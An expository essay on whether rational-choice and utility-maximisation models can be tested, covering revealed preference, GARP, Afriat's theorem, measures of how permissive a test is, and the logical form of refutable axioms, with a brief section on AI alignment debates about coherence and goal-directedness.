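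The proposal does not make the model falsifiable if the only evidence of what people care about is the choices under test. Maurice's circular choices would prove that he cares about how staying at home looks, and any other circle would prove something similar. Dreier therefore suggests asking Maurice. If he prefers mountaineering to home because of how the two compare, the finer description is correct. If he had not noticed the circle, or had noticed and did not care, his choices still violate the model. His answer and his choices together can therefore refute the model, even though his choices alone could not.

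Mamou's example of Mauricette shows what the answer adds, because her choices alone don't distinguish her from Maurice. She makes the same three choices, but only because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices fit a ranking if one splits Rome instead of home. From best to worst, the ranking is: Rome having declined mountaineering, mountaineering, home, and Rome having declined home.

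Asking is harder in Allais's case. People can say that they would have regretted choosing B, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this shows people divide the outcomes as the theorist does, because regret can affect a preference in many ways. At least in easy cases where asking is impractical, Baccelli and Mongin allow a theorist to infer a person's attitude because it makes sense of the person's choices. This may be a charitable way to understand someone, but it can't test the model, because it assumes that the model fits.

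### Fixing the description in advance

A modeller can avoid depending on people's answers by fixing the description before seeing any choices. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura did something close to this in a 2009 model that Baccelli and Mongin apply to Sen's guest. In the model, a function specifies which options a norm forbids on each menu, and the person chooses from the rest. If the norm forbids the largest piece, the guest must take the small piece from the plate of two and may take the small or medium piece from the plate of three. Only two of the six possible records fit the model, fewer than under any description in the table above.

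Baccelli and Mongin object that independence, restated for permitted options, again holds only vacuously for Sen's guest. They are right about the condition, but the model as a whole is far from empty, because the norm rules out some choices. The model would become empty if the modeller could choose the norm after seeing what the guest chose, since a norm that forbids everything except what the guest took fits any choices.

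How the options are described also determines how much one choice reveals about others. Dekel and Lipman note that one could trivially explain why someone buys insurance by saying that the buyer "just likes to buy insurance policies". The reverse explanation would have worked equally well if the person had refused, and neither implies anything about investments. A fuller explanation is that the person dislikes risk and buys insurance to reduce it. If every option is described by the money it pays in each event, a house policy and a portfolio of shares differ only in their payments, so a person's dislike of risk when choosing one has implications for how they choose the other.

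The fuller explanation can also fail. If the buyer sometimes plays poker with friends, that contradicts the joint hypothesis that the person cares only about money and dislikes risk at every level of wealth. Dekel and Lipman would not be troubled, because the model was meant to predict insurance purchases and one could easily add the enjoyment of games with friends. The addition redescribes the choice after the fact, as Maurice's cowardice did. If it applies only to games with friends, the model keeps some content, because it still could not explain why the same person gambled alone at a casino.

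Fixing how the options are described makes the model falsifiable again, but any test is then a joint test of the description and the preference. A failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. Leaving the description open is worse, because exactly the same situation never occurs twice, as Dekel and Lipman note. If every detail might matter, nobody can use one choice to predict the next.

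Some philosophers instead accept that redescribing the options until every choice fits makes expected utility theory empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which expected utility is a way of organising an account of someone's beliefs and desires, rather than a standard the person could fail to meet. This view is coherent, but those who hold it can no longer claim that a good fit supports the theory.

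### Utility over complete histories

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have had the same argument about machines. Some had argued that a capable system will avoid sure losses, so it will act as if it maximises expected utility and will therefore pursue goals. In 2018 Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can apply to complete histories of the world. One such function gives 1 for each action the system takes after a given history and 0 for any other action. Even a robot that only twitches maximises this function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. For example, paying to travel in a circle is a loss only if returning counts as the same outcome as never having left.

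The replies mostly accept this and look elsewhere for a link between coherence and goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* judges Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is still pressure towards such behaviour, even without a logical guarantee. Training might create this pressure by penalising sure losses and so removing the systems that accept them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is sceptical of that argument and assumes that an agent's goals are a utility function over final outcomes. That assumption limits how the options can be described, much as describing cake by size does, and it has to come from outside the theorem.

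Definitions of goals based on behaviour face a similar problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) shows that one such definition, unless qualified, makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence, so that a stone might count as wanting cheese. Excluding goals the system cannot affect may solve this case, but the paper argues that related cases remain. Reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, but a trained agent may not adopt this reward as its own utility function. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. With such a theory, observers could state in advance which behaviour would refute their account of the agent's goals.

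## Shopping baskets and the test of consistent demand

Economists most often test the fixed-preference model on purchases. Prices and income determine the menu, which contains every basket of goods the shopper can afford. Economists describe each basket only by its quantities, so the description is fixed in advance. There are infinitely many baskets, so nobody can list every conceivable behaviour, but economists can still measure how many fit the model.

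### Revealed preference from budgets

Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on tea and coffee, which the shop sells in any quantity. In the first week, tea costs $3 a unit and coffee costs $4. In the second week, the two prices are swapped. The shopper buys 3 units of coffee in the first week and 3 units of tea in the second.

At the first week's prices, the shopper bought the coffee even though the tea would have cost only $9, leaving $3 over. At the second week's prices, the shopper bought the tea even though the coffee would have cost $9. If the shopper always wants more of both, the first purchase means that they prefer the coffee to the tea, and the second means the reverse.

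Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state the general test in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Let *p*ₜ be the prices in week *t*, *x*ₜ the basket bought, and *p*ₜ · *x* the cost of any basket *x* at those prices. The shopper reveals a preference for *x*ₜ over *x*ₛ if *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ, meaning that *x*ₛ cost no more than the basket bought. The preference is strict if *x*ₛ cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that no circle of revealed preferences contain a strict one.

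With only two goods, it is enough to compare the weeks in pairs, as Crawford and Tian (2026) note in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*. With three or more, a record can violate GARP even though no two weeks contradict each other:

| Week | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Bought for $12 | Rejected basket costing $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $2 | $4 | 4 teas | 4 coffees |
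| 2 | $4 | $3 | $2 | 4 coffees | 4 juices |
| 3 | $2 | $4 | $3 | 4 juices | 4 teas |

The shopper prefers the teas to the coffees, the coffees to the juices and the juices to the teas. Any two weeks are consistent with some preference, because the shopper could not afford one of the two baskets in the week they bought the other.

### Afriat's theorem

A shopper who maximises a utility function that rises with every good must satisfy GARP, since otherwise some basket would have more utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that some such function fits any finite record that satisfies GARP. The proof goes through a set of inequalities. A record satisfies GARP if and only if there are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers *λ*ₜ, one of each for every week, such that for every pair of weeks

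*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

Here *u*ₜ is the utility of the basket bought in week *t*, and one can think of *λ*ₜ as the value of an extra dollar that week. For the shopper who bought 3 coffees and then 3 teas, each basket would have cost $3 less than the other in the week when the shopper rejected it, so the inequalities are

*u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 3*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 3*λ*₂.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible when both *λ*s are positive.

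Suppose instead that the shopper bought 2 teas and 1.5 coffees in the first week, and 3 teas in the second as before. At the second week's prices, the first basket would have cost $12.50, which is $0.50 more than the shopper spent that week. The second inequality becomes *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + 0.5*λ*₂, and the numbers *u*₁ = 3, *u*₂ = 0, *λ*₁ = 1 and *λ*₂ = 6 satisfy both inequalities.

Afriat's inequalities also supply a utility function that explains the purchases. For any basket *x*, calculate *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ) for each week and take the smallest result. With *a* units of tea and *b* of coffee, this gives

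*U*(*a*, *b*) = the smaller of 3*a* + 4*b* − 9 and 24*a* + 18*b* − 72.

The first week's basket has utility 3. Any basket the shopper could have afforded that week satisfies 3*a* + 4*b* ≤ 12, so its utility is at most 3. The second week's basket has utility 0, and by the same reasoning no basket affordable that week has more. The same construction works for any number of weeks and goods. Crawford and De Rock (2013) point out in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that the inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, so a computer can check them with standard methods.

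### Why the shopper must always want more

Without the assumption that more is better, the model would be empty, because constant utility would fit every record, just as it fits every record of choices from menus when ties are allowed. In Afriat's inequalities, constant utility means setting every *u* to the same number and every *λ* to zero, which is why the *λ*s must be positive.

Forbidding constant utility would not be enough to make the model falsifiable. The modeller could give a utility of 0 to every basket the shopper could ever afford, and let utility rise only beyond those baskets. The shopper would always prefer some larger basket, but the function would still fit any purchases.

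The usual assumption is therefore local non-satiation, which means that every basket has a better one arbitrarily close to it. If the shopper rejects a basket that costs less than the one they buy, some basket close to the rejected one is better than it and still affordable. The basket they buy must be at least as good as this nearby basket, so it is strictly better than the one they rejected. Without the assumption, rejecting a cheaper basket would not show that the shopper likes it less, and no circle of choices would be a contradiction.

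### Why concavity adds nothing

Afriat's function is also concave, because it is the smallest of several linear functions. Concavity means that a mixture of two baskets has at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Textbooks often assume concavity, and it seems like a real claim about people because it excludes someone who likes tea alone or coffee alone but dislikes having some of each.

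No finite record of purchases from linear budgets can support or refute the claim that utility is concave separately from the claim that the shopper maximises a locally non-satiated preference. Any record that fits such a preference satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and any record that satisfies GARP also fits the concave utility function that Afriat constructed. In Koopmans and Reiersol's terms, concavity is not observationally restrictive here.

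For example, a shopper with utility *a*² + *b*², where *a* and *b* are the amounts of tea and coffee, always spends the whole budget on the cheaper drink. A shopper with the concave utility *a* + *b* does the same. When the prices are equal, the first shopper buys only tea or only coffee, and the second is indifferent between all baskets that use up the budget, so both functions fit either purchase by the first shopper. The two preferences differ in how they rank mixtures, but the first shopper never chooses a mixture on a straight budget line, so that shopper's purchases don't reveal the difference.

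This depends on the budgets being linear. Suppose a shop sells only fixed hampers, and a customer chooses 4 teas over a hamper of 3 teas and 3 coffees, and also chooses 4 coffees over that mixed hamper. If utility is concave, 2 of each drink must be worth at least the average value of 4 teas and 4 coffees, and so at least as much as 3 of each. That contradicts the assumption that more is better. The choices refute concavity but not the wider model, because the utility function *a*³ + *b*³ fits them, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of teas and coffees. It gives 64 to four of either drink alone and 54 to the mixed hamper.

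Other common assumptions do rule out some purchases from linear budgets. Dziewulski and colleagues note that some purchase records fit a utility function but not a differentiable one. In the tea and coffee example, suppose a shopper bought 12/7 units of each drink in both weeks. Two budget lines with different slopes would then touch the same indifference curve at that basket, so the utility function would need a kink there. Crawford and De Rock report that quasi-homotheticity, which makes purchases of each good a straight-line function of income at given prices, rules out nothing further unless prices in different weeks are proportional. The same assumption can therefore rule out purchases for one set of budgets but not for another.

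### Measuring the share of records that fit

In the tea and coffee example, a conceivable behaviour is a pair of baskets, one on each week's budget line. The lines cross where the shopper buys 12/7 units of each drink. The first basket is affordable in the second week only if it contains at most 12/7 units of tea. The first line runs from 0 to 4 units of tea, so 3/7 of it is affordable in the second week. The same fraction of the second line is affordable in the first week.

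A violation requires both baskets to lie in these sections, which means spending less than 3/7 of the budget on the cheaper drink in both weeks. If all points on a line count equally, such pairs make up 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49 of all possible pairs. The model's permissiveness is therefore 1 − 9/49 = 40/49, or about 0.82.

Now suppose the shopper's income doubles to $24 in the second week. Any basket that costs $24 then would have cost at least $18 in the first week, when the shopper had only $12. The budget lines never cross, so the first purchase cannot reveal a preference for the first basket over the second. No circle is possible, so the model is empty on those budgets. The table shows how prices and income affect whether the model is empty.

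| Prices of tea and coffee in each week | Income in each week | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|
| $3 and $4, then $4 and $3 | $12, then $12 | 0.82 |
| $1 and $2, then $2 and $1 | $12, then $12 | 0.89 |
| $3 and $4, then $4 and $3 | $12, then $14 | 0.87 |
| $3 and $4, then $4 and $3 | $12, then $24 | 1 |
| $3 and $4, both weeks | $12, then $12 | 1 |

In the last row, the shopper faces the same budget twice and may buy anything both times, because they may like the two baskets equally. The test rules out the most behaviour when relative prices differ a little and real income hardly changes. It often rules out less in household records, because total spending can grow from year to year by more than relative prices change.

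When there are infinitely many options, a model can have a permissiveness of 1 without being empty. If the second week's income is $16, the two budget lines meet only where the shopper buys 4 teas and no coffee. Buying that basket in the second week, after buying any other in the first, violates GARP. The model excludes these records, but its permissiveness is still 1 because they make up 0% of all possible records.

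### Hit rates and random shoppers

Because a permissive model fits easily, the proportion of people who pass its test is hard to interpret alone. The economist Reinhard Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, proposed subtracting the model's permissiveness, which Selten called the area:

*m* = *r* − *a*,

where *r* is the hit rate, the proportion of observations that fit, and *a* is the area. An empty model always fits, so its hit rate and its area are both 1 and it scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that excludes almost everything and still fits everyone scores close to 1. The score is negative if people fit the model less often than its area would suggest.

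On the two tea and coffee budgets, a group in which everyone passed would score only 9/49, or about 0.18, and a group in which 80% passed would score slightly below zero. In a field experiment on charitable giving, Adena, Huck and Rasul found that utility maximisation could account for the behaviour of at least 80% of individuals. That hit rate would be impressive on budgets where few records fit the model, but not on these two.

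Selten derived the subtraction formula from a set of axioms, and Crawford and De Rock note that other axioms would lead to other formulas. The choice of formula can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model fits everyone and has an area of 0.82, while another fits 30% of people and has an area of 0.05. On Selten's measure, the first scores 0.18 and the second 0.25. If we instead divide each score by 1 − *a*, the highest score possible with that area, the first scores 1 and the second 0.26.

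An older method finds the same area by imagining a random shopper. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random from their budget lines, with every point equally likely. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, calculated how often such a consumer would violate GARP on the budgets real people had faced, which is the test's power against random choice. In practice, a computer draws a random basket from each budget, checks GARP, and repeats this many times. On the tea and coffee budgets the power is 9/49, and in general it is 1 minus the area, provided that both calculations weight the baskets equally.

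Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to the purchases of real households. They observed that when data pass a revealed preference test, it is hard to tell whether the result is a triumph for economic theory or a warning that "almost anything goes". For each set of budgets, they measured the size of the set of baskets that satisfy GARP relative to the set of all baskets that use up the money. The working-paper version (Beatty and Crawford, 2010) describes the data as a large, nationally representative panel survey of Spanish consumers covering a broad range of goods. They concluded that taking this relative size into account can lead economists to "radically reassess" how well the theory performs. A household that passes may have made consistent choices, or it may have faced budgets on which almost any choices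 would have passed.

### What happens as goods are added

Crawford and Tian prove that, with a fixed number of observations, the share of behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as goods are added. The test therefore eventually becomes easier to pass, even though the shopper has more trade-offs to get right. In their first illustration, adding a third good raises the share from 40/49 to about 0.95.

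The tea and coffee example can be extended to show why. Suppose that half of the goods cost $3 in the first week and $4 in the second, and the other half cost $4 and then $3. The shopper has $12 each week. As before, a violation requires the shopper to spend less than 3/7 of the budget on the cheaper half in both weeks. If every way of dividing the budget counts equally, the permissiveness is:

| Goods | Permissiveness |
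|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.994 |

A random division of a budget between two goods is often lopsided. With 100 goods, most divisions spread the money thinly over many of them, so the cheaper half of the goods nearly always gets close to half of the budget. Crawford and Tian compare this to tossing coins, where a long series of tosses rarely produces a large majority of heads.

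The general proof has three steps.

1. One week's basket is affordable in another week if it would use up no more than the whole of that week's income. For each good, take its price as a fraction of income in the other week and divide by the same fraction in the week of purchase. The basket is affordable if the average of these ratios, weighted by the share of money spent on each good, is at most 1. With tea and coffee, the ratios are 3/4 and 4/3, and their unweighted average is 25/24.
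2. Going round any circle of weeks, each good's ratios multiply to 1, because its price returns to where it started. An average of different positive numbers exceeds their geometric mean. If the ratios differ between goods, it follows that at least one step in the circle has an unweighted average above 1.
3. To make that step affordable, the shopper must spend disproportionately on goods with low ratios. Among all ways of dividing a budget between *K* goods, the fraction that lean far enough in this direction shrinks exponentially as *K* grows.

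The theorem needs two conditions. The price ratios must stay between fixed limits, and every circle must contain a step whose average stays above 1 by some fixed amount, however many goods there are. The permissiveness is then at least

1 − *C* e^(−*cK*),

where *C* is the number of possible circles, which is 1 for two weeks, 5 for three and about a million for ten. The constant *c* depends on the two conditions but not on the number of goods. The bound establishes the direction but can be very loose. For the example with 100 goods, it guarantees a permissiveness of only 0.12, when the true figure is 0.994. Nor does the theorem imply that every single added good makes the test weaker.

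Crawford and Tian ran simulations based on supermarket scanner data to find out how quickly the content disappears at realistic prices. The data cover nearly a million purchases by 2,100 households in the Denver area between 1993 and 1995. They used the data to estimate how widely prices vary relative to weekly spending, then drew random prices and baskets.

| Observations | Goods needed for permissiveness above 0.9 | Goods needed for 0.95 |
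|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 20 | 13 | 15 |

Even with 50 observations, permissiveness reaches 0.95 by 20 goods. Smaller price differences lower it more than extra observations do. With 25 observations, halving the spread of prices (the standard deviation of their logarithms) raises the number of goods needed for a permissiveness of 0.9 from 14 to 42.

That sensitivity calls for some caution about the headline figures. The simulations draw the prices of all goods from one distribution, so the price of milk in one week seems to be no help in predicting its price in the next. Real shop prices are steadier. If steadier prices reduce the spread between weeks, the content would disappear more slowly than in the main simulations, though changes in weekly spending would have the opposite effect.

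The model is still falsifiable, because whenever two budgets cross, some pair of purchases violates GARP, however many goods there are. With 100 goods, a shopper would refute the model by spending everything each week on the half that were dearer that week than in the other. But passing the test on such budgets is very weak evidence for the model, because nearly every way of spending the money would pass.

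### Restoring content

One response is to assume that preferences are separable, meaning that goods fall into groups and the shopper's preferences within a group do not depend on purchases outside it. Someone's ranking of vegetables, for example, would not change with the clothes they bought. Purchases must then be consistent within every group as well as overall. Crawford and Tian simulated this with 24 goods and ten observations. Under weak separability, the groups' utilities can combine in any increasing way, while under additive separability they are added together.

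| Assumption about the 24 goods | Permissiveness, weak | Permissiveness, additive |
|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| 3 groups of 8 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 6 groups of 4 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

The figures for weak separability are upper limits, because the full test is too hard to compute and Crawford and Tian checked only some necessary conditions. Even so, with six small groups, random choices would rarely pass a test that almost nobody could fail before. The test is stricter because the model assumes more, so a shopper who fails may still have perfectly consistent preferences that do not divide into those groups, as when someone buys more milk because they have bought more coffee.

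Many applications already rely on separability implicitly, because the data omit some goods. Suppose the shopper who bought 3 coffees and then 3 teas also bought 4 juices at $1 each in the second week, but the record covers only tea and coffee. If juice also cost $1 in the first week, the complete second basket would have cost $13 that week, more than the $12 the shopper spent, so the apparent violation disappears. Crawford and De Rock cite a 1988 result by the economist Hal Varian that if all the prices or all the quantities of a single good are missing, one can always fill them in so that the record passes the test. The model is then empty unless the observer assumes that the recorded goods form a separate group.

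Experimenters can choose the budgets themselves. Crawford and Tian examined a design by Choi and colleagues that draws budgets at random but discards those that are too small in every direction. With 25 budgets and 20 goods, this design has a permissiveness of 0.60, compared with 0.99 for budgets drawn from the scanner-based distribution. This is a large improvement, but a random shopper would still pass the test more often than not.

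Another design adapts to the subject by passing each new budget through the basket the subject has just chosen, which is meant to make the budgets cross in useful places. In the simulations with 20 budgets, it did worse than random budgets. With ten goods, its permissiveness was 0.97, against 0.77 for random budgets. Crawford and Tian explain that when one relative price is extreme, forcing the next budget through the last basket can push that budget so far in or out that it rarely crosses the others. They recommend such designs only where prices vary little or where the experimenter orders the budgets carefully.

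### Whether all behaviours should count equally

All these figures treat every division of the budget as equally likely or equally important. Crawford and De Rock write that there are many alternatives to rational choice but "no obvious benchmark". The tea and coffee budgets show how much depends on the one we choose:

| How a random shopper divides the $12 | Chance of satisfying GARP |
|---|---|
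| Every division equally likely | 0.82 |
| At least a third on each drink, with all such divisions equally likely | 0.92 |
| Everything on one drink, chosen by tossing a coin | 0.75 |

The same records fit in all three rows. If the budgets do not cross, the chance of a fit is 1 whatever the shopper's habits. The benchmark therefore affects only the measure of how much a non-empty model excludes, not whether a model is empty.

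The benchmark matters more when there are many goods, because the theorem about added goods relies on most baskets being spread thinly. In the earlier example, half of the prices rise and half fall. If the shopper instead spends the whole budget each week on one good picked at random, a violation occurs whenever both picks cost $4 in the week of purchase, which happens a quarter of the time. The permissiveness is therefore 0.75, whether there are two goods or 2,000. Real households buy only a few of the thousands of products in a supermarket, so their baskets lie somewhere between a single good and a thin spread across all of them. The theorem is correct about the share of all possible behaviour that the model allows, but that share may be a poor guide to how often plausible mistakes would go undetected.

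Several researchers have therefore looked for a more realistic alternative. Crawford and De Rock describe a proposal by Andreoni and colleagues to draw the random baskets from choices people actually made. *Are consumers rational?* also generates random behaviour, by reshuffling data, but makes that behaviour the null hypothesis, so the burden of proof falls on the claim that consumers are rational. But if most people in the sample have sensible and similar preferences, baskets drawn from their choices may often pass the test, which will then look weak even though it could detect other kinds of behaviour.

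Other approaches do not require specifying a random shopper. Andreoni and colleagues proposed measuring how far a consumer's budgets would have to be adjusted to produce a violation, and other distance-based measures assess how closely a model can approximate behaviour that it does not fit. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) instead assumes that purchases cannot change too sharply when prices or income change a little. Any rule that matches a shopper's choices from enough randomly drawn budgets must then be close to the shopper's true rule. So if the true rule is far from every rational one, the test will very probably detect it.

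The question is then how large a departure from rationality the data could reveal, rather than how a random shopper behaves. Gauthier and colleagues can calculate how many observations are enough to detect a departure of a given size. The calculation requires a limit on how sharply purchases can respond to prices, and they acknowledge this limit may be hard to determine in practice.

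## Claims that no finite set of choices can refute

No finite record of purchases from ordinary budgets can test whether utility is concave. The claim that a person has a utility function at all is equally untestable, even though some preferences cannot be represented by one. Economists routinely write preferences as utility functions, so it matters whether doing so assumes something about people or is only convenient notation.

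### A preference with no utility function

Suppose a shopper always prefers the basket with more tea, and considers coffee only when the amounts of tea are equal. Let (*a*, *b*) be a basket with *a* units of tea and *b* of coffee. The shopper prefers (*a*, *b*) to (*c*, *d*) if *a* > *c*, or if *a* = *c* and *b* > *d*. Economists call this preference lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way. It ranks every pair of baskets and contains no circles, but if both drinks are infinitely divisible, no utility function *u* can represent it:

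1. For every amount *a* of tea, the shopper prefers (*a*, 1) to (*a*, 0), so *u*(*a*, 1) > *u*(*a*, 0). Choose a fraction *q*(*a*) that lies between these two utilities.
2. If *c* is a larger amount of tea than *a*, the shopper prefers (*c*, 0) to (*a*, 1). Both utilities for *c* therefore lie above both utilities for *a*, and so *q*(*c*) > *q*(*a*).
3. Every amount of tea therefore has a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because one can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, but no such list can contain every real number.

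An observer who sees only finitely many of the shopper's comparisons never runs into this problem, because some set of utilities always fits them. Suppose the shopper ranks four baskets in the order (3, 0), (2, 9), (2, 1), (0, 100). The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking. If a fifth basket ranks between two of these, it can be given a utility between theirs. There is always room for another number, so the same method works however many baskets are added.

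The shopper also has a utility function if the shop sells tea only in whole units. The function *a* + *b*/(1 + *b*) then represents the preference, because the coffee term rises with *b* but stays below 1, so it never outweighs a unit of tea. The shopper lacks a utility function only if tea is infinitely divisible, which no one could establish with a measuring scale.

Maximising a utility function and maximising a preference rule out the same finite data sets. Anyone who maximises a utility function is maximising a preference. Conversely, if a finite data set fits some preference, one can number the observed options in order of that preference, and those numbers are a utility function that also fits the data.

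### What an observer can record

Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, use mathematical logic to generalise this example. They first choose a language, which fixes the kinds of statement an observer can record. Two kinds are enough for preferences. The statement *x* R *y* means that *x* is at least as good as *y* for the person, and *x* N *y* means that it is not.

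Both symbols are necessary because failing to observe a preference is different from observing that it is absent. If a person who may be indifferent takes tea when coffee is available, the observer can record tea R coffee, but doesn't learn whether coffee is also at least as good as tea. With only R statements, constant utility would again fit every record, but an N statement rules it out.

A data set is then a finite collection of options with some R and N statements about them, and it may leave some pairs out. A complete pattern specifies every R and N statement that is true across the whole set of options, even if that set is infinite. A theory is a collection of complete patterns, and a data set refutes it if none of those patterns contains the data set.

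The falsifiable closure of a theory contains every complete pattern in which no finite data set refutes the theory. It includes all the theory's own patterns and any others that observation could never tell apart from them. The closure of the theory of utility maximisation includes the lexicographic pattern, although the theory itself does not. The published version, *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014), defines a theory's empirical content as the "least restrictive observationally equivalent theory".

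Chambers and colleagues call a theory falsifiably complete if it equals its closure, so that observation could reveal every departure from it. Utility maximisation is falsifiable, because some data sets refute it, but it is not falsifiably complete. Preference maximisation is falsifiably complete if we assume that exactly one of *x* R *y* and *x* N *y* is true for every pair.

### The form of a refutable axiom

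Their main theorem identifies the axioms that a falsifiably complete theory needs. Each must be a universal negation of a conjunction of atomic statements, where an atomic statement is a single observation such as *x* R *y*. Transitivity has this form:

for all *x*, *y* and *z*, not [(*x* R *y*) and (*y* R *z*) and (*x* N *z*)].

So does the requirement that a person can compare any two options:

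for all *x* and *y*, not [(*x* N *y*) and (*y* N *x*)].

The axioms take this form because a data set that refutes a theory is a finite list of observations, and the matching axiom rules out those observations occurring together. If a theory is falsifiably complete, the axioms for all its refuting data sets exclude every pattern outside the theory. Conversely, any pattern that violates an axiom of this form contains the forbidden observations, which make up a finite data set that refutes the theory.

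The claim that every pair satisfies either *x* R *y* or *x* N *y* does not have this form, because an observer who has recorded neither statement for a pair may not have checked that pair.

According to the working paper, even without this claim, the content of preference maximisation consists of the two axioms above and a ban on recording both *x* R *y* and *x* N *y*. This list seems too short. Suppose an observer records tea R coffee, coffee R juice, juice R milk and tea N milk. No preference fits this record, yet it violates none of the three axioms, because transitivity covers only three options at a time and the record doesn't compare tea with juice or coffee with milk.

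The remedy is to forbid circles of every length, which takes infinitely many axioms, at least one for each length. The strong axiom of revealed preference, as stated in *General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2017), does this in the same way as GARP. Two observations are always enough to show a violation of the weak axiom, but no fixed number is always enough for the strong axiom, because the shortest circle in a record can have any length.

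### White swans and other universal claims

Popper held that only universal claims are falsifiable, and illustrated this with swans. One non-white swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "there is a non-white swan", since a non-white one may live elsewhere. "All swans are white" also has the form the theorem requires: for all *x*, not [*x* is a swan and *x* is not white].

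Observers can refute the claim that all swans are white only if they can record that a swan is not white. If a birdwatcher's camera picks up only white birds, none of the photographs could refute the claim, even though it still covers every swan.

The same thing happens with preferences if an observer can record only R statements. "For all *x* and *y*, *x* R *y*" is universal, but refuting it would take an N statement, which the observer can't record. Any recorded R statement would refute "For all *x* and *y*, not *x* R *y*". Chambers and colleagues show that the universal claims are the same as the refutable ones when every observable relation has an observable opposite, so Popper's link between universality and refutability holds under that condition.

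Some claims can be confirmed even though they cannot be refuted. Under egalitarian equivalence, a theory of fair division, an allocation is fair if there is one bundle of goods that each person finds exactly as good as their own share. Finding such a bundle proves that the allocation is fair, but ruling out a finite number of bundles never proves that it isn't. Chambers and colleagues do not count this against the theory, which is about how to divide goods, not how people behave.

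### When two hypotheses exclude more together

A claim with no content of its own can still add content to another claim. Suppose a café owner believes that every customer likes tea, and that nobody who likes tea ever buys coffee. Buying tea shows that a customer likes it, but no purchase on its own shows that a customer dislikes it, so the owner can't refute the first belief by itself. The second belief alone rules out only customers who buy both drinks, but together the two beliefs rule out any customer buying coffee.

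| Record | Every customer likes tea | Nobody who likes tea buys coffee | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer buys tea | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A customer buys coffee | Fits | Fits | Refuted |
| The same customer buys both | Fits | Refuted | Refuted |

The belief that everyone likes tea can never be refuted on its own. Together with the other belief, it implies that nobody buys coffee, which a single coffee sale would refute. Chambers and colleagues prove that combining theories can add content in this way only if at least one of them is not falsifiably complete.

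The test of consistent demand depends on combining the claim that a shopper maximises some preference with the claim that this preference is locally non-satiated. Neither claim rules out any purchases on its own, but together they imply GARP.

### The dispute over whether maximisation is testable

In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland argued that criticising the maximisation hypothesis is futile because nobody can verify or refute it. His version of the hypothesis was that every decision-maker maximises something. No one can check every decision-maker, so no one can verify it. Showing that a person does not maximise a particular objective doesn't refute it either, because the person might maximise something else, and no one can check every possible objective.

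Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, answer with a claim of the same logical form. Suppose someone claims that during the first year of life everybody breathes in some air pollutant that makes people completely bald by the age of 25. A 30-year-old with hair refutes this without anyone examining any pollutants, even if there are infinitely many of them.

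A circle of choices works in the same way. If someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, no fixed ranking fits all three choices. Herbert Simon made the underlying distinction in 1985 between claims that some observable thing exists, which may be impossible to refute, and claims that some hidden thing exists, which can still restrict what we observe. Philippe Mongin similarly argued in his 1986 reply to Boland that a theory with universal implications for observable behaviour meets the logical condition for falsifiability, even if its usual statement begins with "there is".

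Chambers and colleagues (2017) prove a more general result. Suppose universal axioms would describe a theory completely if its hidden relations, such as a person's preference, were observable. Then universal axioms also describe the theory's implications for observable behaviour alone. The strong axiom does this for preference maximisation.

Their result doesn't cover some theories with hidden parts, such as the theory that each man in an infinite population can be matched with exactly one woman. Even if the matching were visible, the theory would still include the claim that a partner exists for each man. A universal axiom also doesn't always give a usable test. Suppose a theory forbids circles of *k* people in which each loves only the next, but only if computer program number *k* runs for ever. Someone might find a forbidden circle and be unable to prove that it was forbidden, because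 no general method can establish that a program will never stop.

Bruce Caldwell accepted Boland's conclusion in 1983, but for different reasons. He argued that the hypothesis doesn't specify what people maximise, so it could be something undefined, such as "glitch". Dasgupta and colleagues reply that a ranking by glitch restricts choices as much as any other ranking. Caldwell also argued that one could blame any violation on a change in the person's preferences or information. In response, they define the hypothesis as a single ranking behind all the choices, so that a change of preference counts as a violation.

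Dasgupta and colleagues nevertheless agree with Boland that nobody can test maximisation by itself, because an observer cannot know how the person describes the options. For example, a diner who chooses beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones seems inconsistent only to an observer who ignores the weather.

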